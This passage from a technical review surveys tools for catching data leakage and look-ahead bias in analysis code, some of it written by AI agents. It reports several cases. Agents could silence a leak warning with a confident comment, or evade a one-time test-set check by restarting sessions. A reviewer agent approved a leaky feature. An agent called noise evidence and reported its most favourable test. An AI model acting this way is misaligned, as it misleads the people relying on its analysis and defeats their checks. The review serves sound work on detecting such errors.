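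Static checks for look-ahead bias also exist. *Report2Alpha-Bench* (2026) checked 3,897 candidates from trading-research agents for code that used a day's prices before they were known. The first pass flagged 627, but 417 of these turned out to read only the previous day's values. The other 210 did read the day's closing price, in a step that checked whether a stock could be traded. The check can't follow a table that the code refers to by a second name, so the researchers treat passing it as necessary but not sufficient.

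### Asking a small language model one question at a time

Somebody has to write new rules in a static checker for each new type of leak. For *scicode-lint*, Samsonau (2026) instead had large language models write 66 questions, each about one kind of mistake. A small model running on a local computer then answers each of these questions about a file. Shortened, the question about line 1 of the pipeline would be whether the script computes preprocessing statistics from data that include test samples.

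One of the exceptions listed in the questions is that the model should not report a leak if a comment in the code says it is intentional. This avoids unnecessary warnings for people who know what they are doing, but an agent's confident comment explaining its own leaky line could also suppress the warning.

The results depend heavily on the code tested:

| Code | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
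| 50 AI-written scripts with 148 planted mistakes | 58% | 85% |
| Yang and colleagues' labelled notebooks, preprocessing leakage | 65% | 100% |
| The same notebooks, multi-test leakage | 80% | 18% |
| Code from 38 published papers, all kinds of mistake | 62% | not measured |
| Code from 35 further papers, all kinds of mistake | 54% | not measured |

The tool was right 97.7 percent of the time on short test files written for the questions, which is weak evidence of its accuracy on real research code. In the notebooks, it found every preprocessing leak but also raised about 11 false alarms for every 20 leaks it found. It found no overlap leakage.

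For the published papers, another language model judged whether each warning was correct. Many of the correct warnings were about problems such as missing random seeds. The tool rated 21 warnings as critical, a category that includes data leakage, and only five of those were correct. Samsonau used a model with only 8 billion parameters, and a larger one might do better.

### Refusing the leaking call

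Roth's *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows* describes a library for Python and R that is meant to prevent leaks instead of finding them afterwards. The library reduces an analysis to eight operations, governed by four rules: use each test set for only one assessment, prepare data only after splitting, never train on test data, and never train on data that did not come from the split.

To enforce these rules, `split` records a fingerprint of each part of the data, computed from its contents. The operations that prepare data, train a model or score it look up the fingerprint before they start. A user can score models on the validation data as often as needed, but the library refuses a second look at the test data:

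```python
s = ml.split(df, target="y", seed=42)
m = ml.fit(s.train, "y", algorithm="rf", seed=42)
ml.evaluate(m, s.valid)       # allowed any number of times
ml.assess(m, test=s.test)     # allowed once
ml.assess(m, test=s.test)     # PartitionError: test holdout already assessed
```

Calling `ml.fit(s.test, "y")` fails in the same way, so an analyst can't repeat the mistake in line 4 of the pipeline, which trains on the test part. These checks turn a silent mistake into an explicit error, which an agent is good at correcting.

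But the library can't see what happened to the table before the split. Roth acknowledges that a column calculated from the labels beforehand gets through. The noise example shows how serious that can be:

```python
keep = screen(X, y)                          # uses the labels of all 50 cases
df = pd.DataFrame(X[:, keep]).assign(y=y)
s = ml.split(df, target="y", seed=42)        # accepted
```

Roth says the library rejects workflows that select features before the split. It does reject a screened table given directly to `fit`. But the specification sets no condition on the table given to `split`, so the library would probably accept the version above, and the model would again appear to predict noise.

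Splitting the same data again with a new seed also produces a test set that the library counts as unused. Restarting Python clears the library's records, so an agent that starts a new session for each attempt could evaluate every attempt on the same test data without getting an error. Users can also turn the checks off with one setting. Nobody has yet tested whether the library reduces leakage in code written by people or AI models.

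Scikit-learn's Pipeline prevents preprocessing leakage when it contains every preprocessing step. But Yang and colleagues' checker flagged such leakage in 18.1 percent of the notebooks that used pipelines. The flagged notebooks often ran some preprocessing steps outside the pipeline.

A stricter design limits what agents can write so that they can't introduce the error. In an early version of the trading system in *AQuA* (2026), one agent wrote features in code and another reviewed them for look-ahead bias. The reviewer approved a feature that divided the volume traded so far by the volume for the whole day. Suppose 2 million shares of a stock have changed hands by 11:00. The feature is 0.25 if the day's total is 8 million and 0.125 if it is 16 million, so its value at 11:00 reveals how much trading is still to come. After a person found the error, the developers stopped letting agents write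 feature code and gave them a fixed list of operations to combine. This prevents the mistake if every operation on the list is safe, but agents can no longer build features that the list doesn't support.

### Shuffling the labels

The remaining checks run the analysis on altered data. On shuffled labels, a sound analysis should score at chance. If `pipeline` runs all seven lines above and returns the score, the test is short:

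```python
scores = [pipeline(X0, rng.permutation(y)) for _ in range(100)]
print(np.mean(scores))        # about 0.5 if the analysis is sound and the classes are equal
```

As written, line 4 would give a score close to 100 percent, because the random forest has memorised the shuffled labels of the test rows. Correcting line 4 leaves the leak in line 1, which would keep the score well above 50 percent if `X0` has thousands of columns.

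The last fault is harder to detect. With 50 test cases, a single accuracy has a standard error of about 7 percentage points, while picking the better of two worthless models raises the accuracy by at most about 4 points on average. A bias that small is hidden by the noise in a single shuffle, but averaging the accuracy over 100 shuffles can reveal it. Roth cites an experiment by Varma and Simon with 40 cases and random labels, in which the same cross-validation both tuned the model and measured its error. The reported error was 38 to 42 percent, although the true error was 50 percent.

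The shuffle has to come before the first step that uses the labels. If an analyst keeps the columns selected in line 1 with the real labels and shuffles afterwards, those columns have no relation to the new labels, so the score falls to chance and the test does not detect the leak.

For the same reason, shuffling the outcomes could have exposed the imputation error in Muchlinski's civil war study only if someone had started from the raw data. The imputation function would then have filled the gaps using the shuffled outcomes, and the models would still have scored well. Researchers who had only the imputed file would have seen the score drop to chance. The test also misses duplicates, because shuffling usually gives two copies of the same X-ray unrelated labels.

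### Cutting the data at a date

A program can test for look-ahead bias by computing a feature on all the data, then removing everything after a chosen date and computing it again. Values up to that date should stay the same, since they should not depend on later data.

Suppose a series has the values 10, 12, 11, 15 and 22 from Monday to Friday. One feature subtracts the mean of the whole sample, which is 14. Another subtracts only the mean of the values so far. After a cut on Wednesday evening, the sample mean is 11:

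| Day | Value | Minus whole-sample mean, all rows | Minus whole-sample mean, after the cut | Minus mean so far, all rows | Minus mean so far, after the cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 10 | −4 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tuesday | 12 | −2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Wednesday | 11 | −3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Thursday | 15 | 1 | | 3 | |
| Friday | 22 | 8 | | 8 | |

The first feature changes on all three remaining days, so it used Thursday's and Friday's values. The second stays the same. In code, the comparison takes one line:

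```python
np.allclose(feature(data)[:3], feature(data[:3]))    # False means that later rows mattered
```

Cutting the data at only one point can miss a leak by coincidence. If Thursday's value had been 10 and Friday's 12, the whole-sample mean would have been 11 with or without those two days, and the faulty feature would have passed. Testing several cuts, or replacing the later rows with random values, makes such a coincidence unlikely.

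Freqtrade, a program for automated trading, has a built-in command that repeats a backtest in a similar way and checks whether any indicators or trades change. The documentation for Flox's *lookahead detector*, a static checker, recommends adding such a test because the checker misses some cases, such as a function that reads future data internally.

Wang's benchmark for trading agents checks for look-ahead by replacing all prices and headlines after a chosen time, the cut, with random ones and replaying the agent's recorded replies. Everything the agent saw up to the cut must stay identical. Whether the check catches a leak can depend on where the cut falls. Suppose the agent decides on Friday at 16:00, and a faulty match by calendar date shows it a headline from 16:05. A cut at Friday's close replaces that headline and exposes the leak, but a cut on the following Tuesday leaves the headline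 in place, so the check misses it. With cuts at fixed points in the period, the check missed every one-day leak that Wang planted in the 2026 data. It caught all 48 planted leaks across the three periods when the cuts were on decision days.

### Giving an agent pure noise

An agent can misread a clean dataset even when no information leaks. *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* (Rewolinski, Zane and colleagues, 2026) tested for this by giving OpenAI's GPT-5.2-Codex both real and meaningless data. The tests used 11 published datasets, each with a yes-or-no question that the agent answered on a scale from 0 (a firm no) to 100 (a firm yes).

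To produce noise, the researchers shuffled every column independently, which destroys all relations between columns. They also made changes that should not affect the answer, such as adding irrelevant columns, hiding or swapping column names, or stating that the answer was probably yes or probably no. Swapping names is less harmless than intended, because it might mislead a careful person too. The agent analysed each dataset 100 times with the real values and 100 times with shuffled ones, each time with one of these supposedly harmless changes.

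A yes counted as well supported if the average answer on real data was significantly above 50 and the answers overlapped little with those on noise. Overlap runs from 0 (none) to 1 (identical), and the limit was 0.2. Five of the 11 datasets passed both tests. These are some of the results:

| Question | Average answer on noise | Average answer on real data | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do better-looking teachers get better ratings? | 7 | 70 | 0.00 |
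| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 30 | 53 | 0.10 |
| Do smaller classes go with better results? | 17 | 56 | 0.28 |
| Does having children reduce affairs? | 30 | 21 | 0.75 |
| Do children's use of social cues and preference for the majority vary with culture and age? | 32 | 34 | 0.84 |

Rewolinski and colleagues conclude that a "yes" answer is poorly supported in six datasets. In five of these, the agent's average answer was "no", so most users would not have been misled. But a user normally runs the analysis once, and a single run could produce a "yes" on any of the 11 datasets.

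They do not report how often the agent answered yes on noise. The average answer to noise was between 7 and 32 on every dataset, so yes was not the typical response. But some wrong answers were emphatic. In one shuffled dataset, 25.7 percent of people without children had had an affair, compared with 24.7 percent of those with children. The agent's two tests gave p-values of 0.78 and 0.87, so chance alone would usually produce a difference at least that large. The agent still called this evidence that children reduce affairs and answered 80. In other cases, it ran several tests and based its answer on the most favourable one.

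A second agent that reviewed the analyses could not reliably tell which conclusions were unstable. It estimated how often a repeat would give a more positive answer, but on noise data its estimates had a correlation of only 0.18 with the actual results. Running the analysis repeatedly is more informative but takes more compute. For eight of the datasets, five to ten runs were usually enough to reach the same verdict as 100, but the mortgage question needed nearly all 100.

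### Dates and purposes that the code does not contain

The checks catch different errors, and some errors pass all of them. The table applies four of the checks to cases from earlier sections:

| Error | Static analysis (Yang and colleagues) | Roth's library | Label shuffle | Date cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columns screened before the split | Caught | Missed if `split` receives the screened table | Caught | Does not apply to undated rows |
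| Evening headline matched to that day's close | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught if the cut falls on that day |
| Length of stay used to predict death at admission | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Today's credit score used for an old loan | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |

The date cut misses the last two because it relies on the date attached to each row. If an analyst removes all loans made after 2023, the remaining rows keep the same feature values, including today's credit scores.

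*Look-Ahead-Freedom as Temporal Non-Interference* (Fonseca, 2026) describes a checker that gives each value two dates: the time it describes and the time it became available. The checker follows the second date through every step of the code and rejects any decision that depends on a value not yet available when the decision was made. It missed none of 33 planted leaks, while a test that compared two runs missed 18. Fonseca designed these leaks to be difficult, so 18 of 33 is not a typical miss rate. The checker also rejects some sound code because it has to assume that functions it cannot inspect leak.

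Fonseca also proves that no program can correctly determine, for every possible pipeline, whether it is free of look-ahead bias. If the time when one value becomes available can depend on the result of another calculation, a perfect checker would have to predict whether any given program will ever finish, which is known to be impossible. In most real pipelines, a publication schedule fixes when the data become available, so a checker can quickly give a definite guarantee.

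The guarantee holds only if the recorded dates are correct. If the bank's table lists a credit score as available on the day of the application, but the bank overwrote the score last month, Fonseca's checker will accept it. LeakBench's provenance check also depended on dates its researchers had assigned by hand. FINCOSMOS could rebuild returns only from trades and prices the agent had delivered.

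The code also doesn't include the purpose of an analysis. The line `train_test_split(images, labels)` is the same whether a model is for a hospital's existing patients or, as in the tissue study, for new ones. Roth's library has a separate command that keeps all of a patient's images in the same part of the split, but the analyst has to choose it. A program could check that choice only if someone had written down which patients the model is for.
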